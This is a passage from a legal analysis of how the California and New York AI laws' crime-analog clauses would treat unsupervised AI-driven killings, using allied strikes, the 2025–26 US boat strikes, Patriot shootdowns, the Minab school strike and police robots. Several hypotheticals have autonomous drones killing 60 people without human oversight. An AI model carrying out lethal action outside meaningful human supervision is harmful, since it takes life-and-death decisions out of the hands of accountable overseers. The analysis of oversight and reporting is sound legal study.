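If the 60 soldiers had instead been resting in a neutral country, Cowen would have called the strike murder, because he thought soldiers lost every right to attack once they entered a country at peace with their own. Today an ally that attacked there might be responsible to the neutral country for violating its territory, but the ally's soldiers would probably keep their immunity if they otherwise followed the law of war. The modern rule seems the better guide for the clause, because the dead would still be enemy soldiers and the violation of neutrality is primarily a wrong by one government against another.

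### An ally outside any war

Now suppose the ally is at peace. Sixty armed exiles are camped in a neighbouring country and planning a raid across the border, but they haven't attacked anyone and no state controls them. The ally sends the drones over the border at night and kills them all.

These facts are close to those of the *Caroline* raid, and on Cowen's reasoning the killings are murder even if the ally's government ordered and publicly defends them. A human soldier would have no combatant immunity outside an armed conflict. Self-defence might justify the strike if the exiles were about to attack, but not if the ally only expected a raid at some point. The ally also had no right to kill them under the deployer reading, unless its own law is enough to give it one. Its own law should not be enough, because any government could then make its killings abroad lawful by passing a statute.

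If the ally had sent a human pilot, New York would probably never try the pilot. The killings happened abroad, the ally could claim immunity for official acts, and a federal judge might order the pilot's release under the law Congress passed after McLeod's trial. The developer would still have to treat the 60 deaths as murder and report them.

The result changes if the 60 are soldiers of the neighbouring state rather than exiles. A military attack by one state on another generally starts an armed conflict, so the ally's soldiers could have combatant immunity even if their government had no right to attack. The law of war may therefore protect soldiers who carry out an illegal invasion while leaving those who kill a band of armed exiles open to a murder charge. Murder law is about the individual's guilt, and the invading government is responsible for starting the war, which explains the difference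 even though it seems backwards when judged by the harm done.

### Allied secrecy and federal objections

A developer may not learn which of these cases it faces before its report is due. An ally might keep a strike secret or delay saying whether it ordered the strike. Britain took more than three years to answer the American demand for redress over the *Caroline*, far longer than the reporting deadline in either California or New York.

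The ally's own immunity would not protect the developer, because the attorney general would be suing an American company over its own reports. The developer might have a stronger defense if the ally bought the system through the federal government, which often buys weapons from American companies for resale to allies. In California, a secrecy term in the developer's federal contract might then override its duty to report, but a secrecy term in a contract made directly with the ally could not.

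The federal government could also object that a state should not judge another country's military operations. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law because it interfered with the president's diplomacy. The law required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Second World War. A developer could cite that decision if California penalized it for not reporting an ally's strike as murder. Its argument would be weaker than the insurers', because SB 53 is not aimed at any foreign policy dispute and incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The argument would be strongest if the president had publicly supported the strike and asked the state not to pursue the case.

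## The US boat strikes since 2025: when the existence of a war is disputed

Since September 2025, the US military has attacked boats it accuses of carrying drugs through the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. The Trump administration defends the attacks as part of an armed conflict with drug cartels. Critics reply that there is no such conflict and that the killings are murder. The question of whether a war existed was easier for Cowen in McLeod's case, because both governments agreed that they had been at peace.

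### The strikes and the secret legal opinion

According to federal judge Paul Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2026), President Trump in July 2025 authorized military force against foreign criminal groups designated as terrorist organizations. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered attacks on suspected smuggling boats, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anyone on board.

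The first attack, on September 2, killed 11 people. Two of them survived the initial strike, and the military killed them with a second one. The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had given a verbal order to leave no survivors. The Pentagon called this false, and Admiral Frank Bradley, who directed the attack, told members of Congress that there had been no such order. According to Just Security, some members who watched the video described two unarmed, shirtless men waving their arms on a capsized piece of the boat. The administration said the aim was to destroy the boat completely.

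CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) put the death toll at at least 248 after an attack on December 5, 2026, though the news agency UPI had already counted 249 deaths after the previous attack, on November 30. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) called the November 30 attack the 73rd that the military had disclosed, but some tallies exceed 80 strikes.

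Three days after the first attack, the Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on the government's authority to carry out the strikes. It is still secret, so most of what the public knows about it comes from leaks. Goddard (2025), in *Memo Blessing Boat Strikes Relies on Trump's Claims*, quoted a New York Times report that the opinion is more than 40 pages long and depends on the premise, drawn largely from the White House's own assertions, that the United States and its allies are in an armed conflict with the cartels. The Intercept (2025) reported that the opinion treats the drugs as lawful military targets because selling them funds the cartels' side of the conflict. According to a CNN report carried by KVIA, the Pentagon notified Congress that the president had determined the smugglers to be "unlawful combatants".

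The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups sued to obtain the opinion. On September 30, 2026, Engelmayer ruled that the government had adopted it as "working law", so two of the privileges the government claimed did not apply. He held that a third privilege, for communications with the president, might still protect the opinion, and ordered the government to tell him who had seen it. In October he refused to reconsider. The ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* lists filings up to November 18 but no release of the opinion.

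A second lawsuit concerns the deaths themselves. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in *Burnley v. United States* alleges that a missile killed six people travelling from Venezuela to Trinidad on October 14, 2025, including Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, Trinidadians returning home after fishing and farm work. The United States (2026) asked the court to dismiss the original complaint, arguing that the families had sued in the wrong place, that they were not entitled to bring one of their claims, and that a statute on deaths at sea displaced the other. A judge could accept all three arguments without deciding whether there was a war. The ACLU's *Burnley v. U.S* listed no ruling by late November. That month, Raw Story's *'Kidnapping and torture' survivors to hammer Trump admin with major lawsuit* (2026) reported that 16 Ecuadorian fishermen were preparing another suit, alleging that American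 forces had abducted and abused them after a drone strike sank their boat.

None of these court documents and news reports describes an autonomous AI system choosing a target or firing a weapon, so the strikes matter here only for the legal question they raise. No single reported strike killed close to the 50 people that the crime-analog clause requires. Even if an unsupervised model had carried out the whole campaign, its developer could argue that the strikes were separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

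### When violence becomes an armed conflict

The threshold for an armed conflict is higher between a state and a non-state group than between two states, because otherwise a government could call every riot or police raid a war. The Geneva Conventions mention conflicts with non-state groups without defining them, and courts generally use the test that the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out in *Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1995), which requires "protracted armed violence between governmental authorities and organized armed groups". In practice, the violence must be intense enough and the group organized enough.

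In later decisions, the tribunal judged intensity by how often and how long the sides fought, what weapons they used, how many people died or fled, and whether the government had to use its army because the police could not cope. Duration matters less than the word "protracted" suggests. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found that a battle of about 30 hours at an Argentine army barracks in 1989 was enough, because the attackers had planned a military operation and fought soldiers.

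A group is organized if it can plan and sustain military operations and make its members follow rules. Judges have looked for a command structure, a headquarters, a supply of recruits and weapons, control of territory, and leaders who can negotiate and enforce a ceasefire. This test is less demanding than the four conditions in *Lindh*, which determine whether a militia's members can be prisoners of war. A group can be organized enough to fight a war even if its fighters wear no uniforms and massacre civilians.

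A group's motives do not matter, so a criminal gang can in principle be a party to an armed conflict. Some scholars think Mexico's fight against the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, which has shot down a military helicopter, has met the test for one.

### The case for a war with the cartels

The government's full argument is secret, so this section has to reconstruct part of its best case. A state can clearly be at war with a group outside its own territory. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court applied the Geneva Conventions' rules for conflicts with non-state groups to the war with al-Qaeda. The reference to "allies" in the reported opinion suggests a way to meet the intensity test. Some Latin American armies have fought heavily armed drug traffickers for years. If those conflicts are wars, the United States could join them without starting its own, as it did when it helped the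 Afghan government fight insurgents.

The government could then defend the attacks as strikes on the cargo. American forces bombed the Islamic State's oil trucks on the theory that whatever pays for a group's fighting is a military target. The United States has long held this theory, though many other countries reject it. Under it, the attacker does not need to know who is on a boat to attack it, but must still weigh any civilian deaths against the military advantage.

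The critics' simplest reply is that the people on the boats were not fighting anyone. Selling drugs is not armed violence, even though drugs kill many Americans, and the United States has carried out nearly all the reported violence at sea. If US strikes alone could meet the intensity test, a president could create a war by killing enough people and then cite that war to justify the killings.

The organization test is even harder for the government to meet. According to the ACLU, the government has not specified which cartels it is fighting, and nobody can assess the command structure of an unnamed group. Calling a group a terrorist organization allows the government to freeze its assets and prosecute its supporters, but the label is little evidence that the group can fight a war. The argument that the strikes help allies also lacks support. Colombia has fought armed groups for decades, but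 its government has accused the United States of murder over the strikes, so it evidently did not regard them as help.

The government's public case for the boat strikes lacks two supports that the al-Aulaqi memorandum had. First, Congress had authorized force against al-Qaeda but has not authorized it against the cartels, although in 2025 the Senate twice rejected resolutions that would have limited the president's military action in the region. Second, al-Qaeda had attacked the United States with the aim of killing people.

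On the public evidence, the critics have the stronger argument. The secret opinion might contain intelligence that changes this, but reports about it suggest it relies more on the president's conclusions than on evidence of fighting.

### What changes if there is no war

In a war, soldiers may kill people for being enemy fighters. They may attack a fighter who is asleep or retreating, and do not have to attempt capture first. Outside war, governments may use force only under the rules for policing and self-defence. According to the ACLU's summary of those rules, the government must first try non-lethal measures such as arrest, and may kill only as a last resort against a concrete and imminent threat of death or serious injury.

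A typical strike seems unlikely to meet that standard. Cocaine on a boat may contribute to deaths months later, after other people have sold it and buyers have taken it, but nobody on board is about to kill anyone. The US Coast Guard has stopped smuggling boats for decades by disabling their engines and arresting the crew. The public authority justification would not help either, because here it depends on the lawful conduct of a war. The ACLU therefore argues that the strikes violate domestic law against murder as well as international law.

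The second strike on September 2 looks unlawful whether or not there was a war. The law of war forbids attacking people who are shipwrecked and no longer fighting, and the Pentagon's manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. The government's best defense is that it was aiming at the remains of the boat and its cargo, but that is a weak reason to kill two men clinging to the wreckage. Many commentators called the second strike a war crime, but Just Security's article argued that there can be no war crimes without a war. If there was no war, there is little legal difference between the two strikes, because the first also killed people who posed no immediate threat.

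The troops might still escape punishment. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes* reported that the Office of Legal Counsel had concluded they would not be exposed to prosecution. American military law also gives soldiers a defence if they didn't know that an order they obeyed was illegal, unless any person of ordinary sense would have known. But neither protection makes the killing lawful, so a developer could not easily rely on either under the crime-analog clause.

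### A ship with 60 people on board

Suppose the army in the drone example belongs to a country that has declared war on a drug cartel. With nobody supervising them, the drones sink a ship carrying cocaine and kill the 60 people on it. The government says the dead were all cartel fighters, while their families say they were fishermen and migrants.

On the ordinary-person reading, the developer doesn't need to know whether there was a war, because a private individual who sank the ship would be a murderer either way. This is a practical advantage, but it comes from treating every attack in every war as murder.

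The other two readings depend on whether there was a war. If there was a war and the 60 were fighters, the answer depends on the law of the soldier's own country, as in a war against rebels. If there was no war, the soldier would be a murderer even if every passenger belonged to the cartel. The deployer reading gives the same results, because an army has no more right than a police force to kill suspected smugglers in peacetime.

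So whether the model's conduct "would constitute" murder can depend on how organized a cartel is and how intense its fighting has been. The system's records don't contain those facts, so a developer could have a complete log of what its model saw and did and still not know whether the conduct would be murder.

A developer that sold only to the US military would still face this problem, because the federal exclusion covers only "lawful activity". If the boat strikes are unlawful, as critics argue, the exclusion would not cover a similar attack by a model. The developer would have to judge whether an operation was lawful, even though it may not be allowed to read the main legal justification for it.

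### Who decides whether there is a war

No international body has general authority to classify conflicts in a way that binds everyone. Governments make their own judgments, and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, makes its own, often in confidence. A court may give a binding answer in a particular case, but usually years later.

In the United States, the president normally decides first whether a war exists. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court left it to President Lincoln to determine whether the Southern rebellion had become a war. But courts do not always defer to the president. In *Hamdan*, the Court applied rules to the conflict with al-Qaeda that President Bush had said did not apply. Just Security noted that the Office of Legal Counsel's published memorandum on the 2026 attack on Venezuela relied heavily on the president's determinations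 of both fact and law. A court that merely accepted such determinations would let the president decide whether his own orders were lawful.

Under SB 53 and RAISE, the developer would have to classify the conflict first, when deciding whether to report the deaths. The state office that receives the report has no special expertise in armed conflict and no power to demand another government's intelligence. The attorney general would have to take a position only to sue the developer for failing to report, and a judge would decide only if the case got that far. Most attorneys general would probably avoid such a case, especially if it required them to contradict the president. If a foreign government had declared the war, the judge might give weight to the State Department's view but would have little reason to accept the foreign government's.

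In practice, then, the developer's own decision will often be the only one. The developer could still report honestly without settling whether there was an armed conflict. It could give the date and the number of dead, state that the model appears to have acted without supervision, and note that the army claims to be at war and that others dispute this. It could explain that it is reporting the killings because they would be murder if there was no armed conflict, and it has not been able to determine whether there was one.

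A company that believes there was a war could also decide in good faith not to report. New York's deadline depends on what the developer reasonably believes, and reasonable lawyers can disagree about whether a conflict meets the *Tadić* test. The company's claim of good faith would be more convincing if it had recorded its reasons at the time and relied on more than the customer's announcement. For the boat strikes, it would have had to explain why it accepted that there was a war when the government had not said which cartels it was fighting.

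## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Minab school strike of 2026: mistakes and human oversight

An army can kill the wrong people by mistake even when everyone agrees that there is a war. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In 2026, American missiles destroyed a school in Minab, Iran. The Patriot cases help explain when a human is really supervising a weapon, and the Minab strike raises the question of how bad a mistake must be before the killing is murder. Frontier models did not exist in 2003, and nobody has shown that one chose the school in Minab.

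### The Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and its software classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. In one mode, an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the battery fires by itself unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode exists because an incoming ballistic missile may leave only seconds to react.

On the night of March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. A British military board of inquiry found that the plane did not answer the battery's electronic query, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both airmen. According to the board, the crew's training had focused on recognizing generic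 threats rather than spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as it changed course.

On April 2, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the radar displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the battery to make its launchers ready but did not order it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

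The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had mistaken one flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms, more than the nine real missiles. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

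### What counts as meaningful oversight

The crime-analog clause applies only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On the natural reading, any one of the three, if meaningful, takes the conduct outside the clause. The current New York text is therefore narrower than the original RAISE Act, which required only that there be no meaningful "intervention". For example, an officer who watched an attack without touching the controls could well have supervised it, even if watching did not count as intervention.

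The word "meaningful" must exclude some human involvement, or the legislatures would have had no reason to include it. A person who has no time to think, or no practical way to refuse, adds nothing to the system's decision. A person who has time to think and can refuse, but knows only what the system displays, is a harder case.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were in that position. They could have refused to fire, and the inquiry thought that even a short delay would probably have saved the plane. Their approval seems meaningful, although they were wrong to give it. If an officer in the drone example looked at video of each target and sometimes rejected one, the attack on the 60 soldiers would also fall outside the clause, even if the officer made a terrible mistake. An officer who approved all 60 targets in a few seconds, without looking at them, would be overseeing the attack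 in name only.

A supervisor who can stop an attack can also be enough, but only if that power works in practice. The operators in the F/A-18 case could have kept the launchers off, but that was little use if they didn't realize that making the launchers ready would fire the missiles. Likewise, an officer who can recall the drones is no longer supervising them once the enemy jams the radio link, unless the system is designed to break off the attack when it loses contact.

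The army in the example could argue that it had exercised oversight in advance by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target. That argument is weak under the clause, because the oversight has to accompany the model's conduct. Nearly every model starts work on somebody's instructions, so if instructions were enough, the clause would cover almost nothing. Detailed limits might still count if someone checked during the operation that the system was staying within them.

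The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if a supervisor can override it. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt from this review.

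The American government has explained that people can exercise appropriate judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. A system that receives its orders only in advance can therefore satisfy the directive while having no meaningful supervision under SB 53 and RAISE.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The group of government experts there decides by consensus, so one country can block a text. Its mandate was to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. A non-binding 2025 draft described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human user intervening in those tasks. The draft called for human judgement and control suited to the circumstances, partly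 through limits on an operation's targets, area and length.

| Human involvement | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | UN draft (2025) | Crime-analog clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves each target | Not an autonomous weapon | Not an autonomous weapon | Does not apply if the approval is meaningful |
| An officer watches and can stop the attack | Autonomous, and needs senior review unless exempt | Autonomous, and needs suitable human control | Does not apply if the officer can stop it in time |
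| The army gives orders only in advance | Autonomous, and allowed after senior review | Autonomous, and the limits set in advance may be enough | Probably applies |

A system can also have enough supervision to fall outside the clause and still violate the directive. If American officers closely watched armed drones hunting enemy soldiers and could call them off at any moment, the clause would not apply, but using the drones without the senior review would still violate the directive. So a developer should not treat a customer's compliance with the directive as proof of supervision, or a missing review as proof that there was none.

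### The Minab strike and the evidence about AI

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school during lessons. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* described three strikes on the compound, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had moved the pupils. The missile was a Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to have used in this war.

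The number of deaths is uncertain. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gave a total of 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. A July letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports of at least 175. All three counts are well above the threshold of 50 in SB 53 and RAISE.

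The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A fence separated it from the base by 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as part of a military site. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note that nobody involved in the strike saw, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites sources who said senior commanders had also bypassed database warnings that information on Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency".

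A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission found that American forces had relied on inadequately verified intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site, had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, and had acted recklessly. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, which is not legally binding. The Pentagon had still not released its own findings by November 26, O'Connor reported, so the mission's account of what American officers knew remains in dispute.

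AI had a part in the wider campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to American officials, the military used the Maven Smart System, a targeting program built by Palantir, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven incorporates Claude, Anthropic's frontier model. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times account in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* is more cautious, reporting that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to point out places of interest to intelligence officers.

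Neither account establishes that AI chose the school. Officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the naval complex had probably been on a target list that the military had compiled over decades. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth likewise referred to preselected lists that included the school. O'Connor mentioned reports of "over-reliance on AI" but identified no error by an AI system. Maven may have passed on the old classification and made it look more reliable than it was, as Just Security suggested. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had been used to identify the school as a target. The public evidence does not support the claim that AI caused the strike, and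 the case is more useful for examining the law on mistakes.

The strike would probably also fall outside the crime-analog clause because people reviewed the targets. Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers would normally have checked them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time available for such reviews was "exceedingly small". The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people were working at once and some targets were on lists prepared years earlier.

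Albergotti also mentioned reports that the military used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. In these accounts of Venezuela and Iran, the model summarizes documents, identifies locations or suggests targets. None of the accounts describes a frontier model killing anyone without human approval.

Unsupervised killing was, however, part of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. A developer whose customer has insisted on this freedom will find it harder to argue that unsupervised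 lethal use was unforeseeable, even though refusing a restriction doesn't prove that the customer plans to do what it forbids.

### When a mistake breaches the law of war

An army may attack only military targets, and must do everything feasible to verify that a target is one. Just Security explained that an attack satisfies the first rule, in the American view, if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. Failing to verify the target is itself a breach, and the school's playgrounds and separate entrances were visible in commercial satellite images.

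A breach of the law of war is not always a war crime. Just Security argued that the treaty governing the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, requires intent and knowledge. On the facts known in March, it said a war crimes prosecution was unlikely to succeed. It described a military charge of dereliction of duty as more realistic, because that offence requires only negligence.

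The UN mission applied a lower standard, under which recklessness was enough. That standard had some support, since the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in *Prosecutor v. Galić* (2003) that recklessness, but not negligence, could satisfy the mental requirement for the crime of attacking civilians. More information had also emerged by September. Just Security had written before Cohen reported that commanders had bypassed warnings, and it had assumed that nobody choosing the target appeared to know the building was a school. A general warning about old data does not identify a particular building as a school, but it makes a claim of simple ignorance harder to accept.

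An American attack that breached these rules through carelessness would fall outside the federal exclusion, even if the killing was not murder.

### When a mistake is murder

A soldier who carelessly kills civilians may lose combatant immunity for that attack, but a prosecutor would still have to prove the mental state that murder requires.

In California, a killing without intent to kill can still be murder if there was implied malice, which requires a dangerous act and conscious disregard for life. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), a case in which two dogs killed a woman in her San Francisco apartment building, the state's Supreme Court held that their keeper had to be aware that her conduct endangered someone's life. Knowing that the dogs might seriously injure someone was not enough. In *People v. Reyes* (2023), the court added that the act must carry a high probability of death. Someone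 who should have noticed the danger but did not may be guilty of manslaughter, but not of implied malice murder.

New York's closest equivalent is murder through depraved indifference to human life. The killer must recklessly create a grave risk of death, which means knowing of an unjustifiable risk and ignoring it, and must also not care whether people live or die. In *People v. Feingold* (2006), a man had filled his apartment with gas to kill himself, and an explosion wrecked neighbouring apartments. The state's highest court held that he had been reckless but not depravedly indifferent to his neighbours' lives, and reduced his conviction for endangering them. A reckless killing without that indifference is normally manslaughter.

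If the drones kill 60 wedding guests after mistaking them for enemy soldiers, the mistake makes no difference under the ordinary-person reading, because a private individual has no right to kill enemy soldiers either. Under the same-role reading, the result depends on what a soldier with the system's information would have known.

If the system checked recent images and saw armed men and military trucks, the mistake may have been reasonable. A soldier who made the same mistake would probably have complied with the law of war and would not be a murderer in either state. The result is the same under the deployer reading, since an army may act on reasonable beliefs about its targets.

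If the system carelessly relied on an old map and mistook the guests for enemy soldiers, the killing could be murder in New York but not in California, although the two AI laws use the same words. In California, express malice is an intention to kill "unlawfully". A soldier who honestly believed that the guests were enemy soldiers arguably lacked that intention, even if the belief was unreasonable, so the killing might be manslaughter. In New York, intending to kill the people in view is enough for murder unless the killer has a justification, and section 35.05 protects officials only when they use their powers reasonably. No court in either state seems to have decided this point for a soldier.

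The difference matters less if the drones were attacking a building the army believed was empty. A human who made that mistake would not have intended to kill anyone, so carelessness would not be murder in either state, though the attack might still be assault in New York.

Suppose the system received a warning that the map was ten years old and attacked anyway. This resembles what Cohen's sources said about the commanders before the Minab strike. If the warning made it likely that the people below were civilians, a California court could well find conscious disregard for life. New York would require more than recklessness for depraved indifference, though the soldier might still be guilty of intentional murder because the mistake was unreasonable. If the system had correctly identified the people as wedding guests, killing them would be murder in both states.

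| What happened before the 60 deaths | Law of war | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system checked carefully and was misled | Probably no breach | Probably not murder | Probably not murder |
| It relied on an old map without checking | Breach | Probably manslaughter | Possibly murder |
| It ignored a serious warning about the map | Breach, and perhaps a war crime | Probably murder | Possibly murder |
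| It identified the people as civilians | War crime | Murder | Murder |

The table uses the same-role reading and assumes that the drones fired at people they could see. It also treats the information the system used as what the imagined soldier knew. That approach is difficult to apply to information like the 2019 note about Minab, because a model might have access to a database containing such a note without ever retrieving it. A human who never opened the file would not have consciously disregarded it, so it makes sense to count only the information that reached the model when it was choosing the target.

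Software can also estimate the probability that a target is military. If a system attacks 1,000 targets, each with a 95% chance of being military, about 50 of the attacks will probably hit something else. That prediction alone shouldn't make every mistake murder, because soldiers also act on uncertain information and the law of war tolerates reasonable errors. It would be different if the army set the system to attack at a probability of 51%. A human who fired on those odds would know that the people targeted were almost as likely to be civilians as soldiers, and the law of war requires attackers to treat people as civilians in case of doubt.

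A developer may have better evidence on these questions than anyone outside the army. Any records it keeps of the model's inputs and outputs may show whether a warning reached the model and what level of confidence it assigned to the target it selected. But a military customer may run the model on its own secure computers and refuse to share the records.

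## Police robots in Dallas and San Francisco: lawful force outside war

Police officers have much less freedom to kill than soldiers do, because they generally need a reason to think a particular person is dangerous. Police in Dallas killed a gunman with a robot in 2016, and San Francisco briefly allowed its police to do the same in 2022.

### Robots under human control

On July 7, 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot dead five police officers during a protest in Dallas. Officers cornered him in a college building, and commanders agreed to use a remote-controlled robot, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper*. The robot carried a pound of C4 explosive, and police killed Johnson by setting it off near him. KFYO, a Texas radio station, reported that no American police department had done this before and that police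 chief David Brown chose the robot because negotiations had failed.

A grand jury, which decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, declined to charge the officers in January 2018, CBS News reported in *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. Grand juries do not normally give reasons, so the decision does little to clarify when police may kill with a robot. The jurors may well have treated the robot like any other weapon and considered only whether the officers had good reason to kill Johnson.

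On November 29, 2022, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots for lethal force in extreme circumstances. Lauer (2022) described the robots as remote-controlled and armed with explosives. Police chief William Scott called them "a last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). A week later, after fierce criticism, the supervisors unanimously reversed the decision, according to Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022). OPB's *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) reported that the board banned this use only "for now" and sent the issue back to a committee.

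Neither case meets the oversight condition of the crime-analog clause. In Dallas, people decided to kill Johnson and operated the robot that killed him. San Francisco's policy also concerned robots that people control.

Most of the later bills would restrict armed robots rather than give them more autonomy. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3049* (2025) would ban police from using weaponized robots. A New York City bill from April 2026 would ban the city's police from arming robots but exempts drones, according to Hoodline's *City Council Rushes To Keep NYPD Robo Cops Unarmed* (2026). In California, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill against armed robots in 2024. He explained that police sometimes use remotely operated robots to deliver "less-lethal force" against barricaded suspects, according to Police Magazine. Another attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 93* (2025),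 failed in February 2026.

A Massachusetts bill got further, passing the state's House by 155 votes to 1, and was before a Senate committee in the summer of 2026, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). It would ban armed robots but let police use robots for bomb disposal and in emergencies involving imminent threats. As Mintz describes it, the emergency exception depends on the threat, not on whether a person is controlling the robot, so it might allow some use of autonomous systems.

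### When police may kill

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, and shooting someone counts as seizing them. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), after an officer shot an unarmed 15-year-old fleeing a burglary, the Supreme Court held that police may not kill a suspect merely to prevent an escape. They need good reason to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Court added that judges must assess force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene.

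The most recent of these cases, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), concerned how far back a court should look when judging an officer's use of force. Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill and started shooting two seconds later, killing him. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, in which Felix could reasonably have feared for his life. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they must also consider earlier events, but left open whether it matters that an officer created the danger. A court applying this standard to a robot would need records from well before the robot fired.

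A killing can violate the Fourth Amendment without being a crime. The victim's family can sue, but whether the officer is guilty of murder normally depends on state criminal law. In *People v. Couch* (1990), for instance, Michigan's Supreme Court held that *Garner* had not changed the state's criminal law on shooting fleeing felons. The crime-analog clause requires a "crime", so a developer should start with the state's rules on justification.

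Section 835a of the California Penal Code, *Reasonable force to effect arrest; Resistance*, which section 196 incorporates, allows an officer to use deadly force only when they reasonably believe it is necessary for one of two purposes. The first is to defend someone against an imminent threat of death or serious bodily injury. The second is to catch a person fleeing after a felony that caused or threatened such harm, if the officer reasonably believes the person will cause more of it unless caught immediately. A threat is imminent only if someone has the present ability, opportunity and apparent intent to carry it out. Fear of future harm is not enough, however likely the harm. Officers must also use other methods when these are reasonably safe and feasible.

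New York's section 35.30, which FindLaw reproduces, gives officers more latitude. An officer may use deadly force when they reasonably believe it is necessary to arrest someone for certain serious offences, including kidnapping and arson, or to arrest a felon who is resisting with a deadly weapon. The section does not expressly require that a fleeing arsonist still be dangerous. An officer who shot a fleeing arsonist who was no longer dangerous could therefore violate the Fourth Amendment as interpreted in *Garner* and still have a defence to murder in New York.

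Under the same section, a private person in New York may also kill in defence of others, or to arrest a murderer in immediate flight, if they reasonably believe it is necessary. The ordinary-person reading therefore has less extreme results for police work than for war. The imagined human may still be guilty where an officer would not be, because a private person making an arrest must be right that the suspect committed the offence, while an officer need only reasonably believe it.

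### Whose belief counts when a robot acts alone

All these rules depend on what an officer reasonably believes. Suppose a police department leaves an armed robot to guard a courthouse overnight with nobody watching, and it shoots a man who is pointing a gun at a cleaner. The officer who switched it on that evening had no belief about this man.

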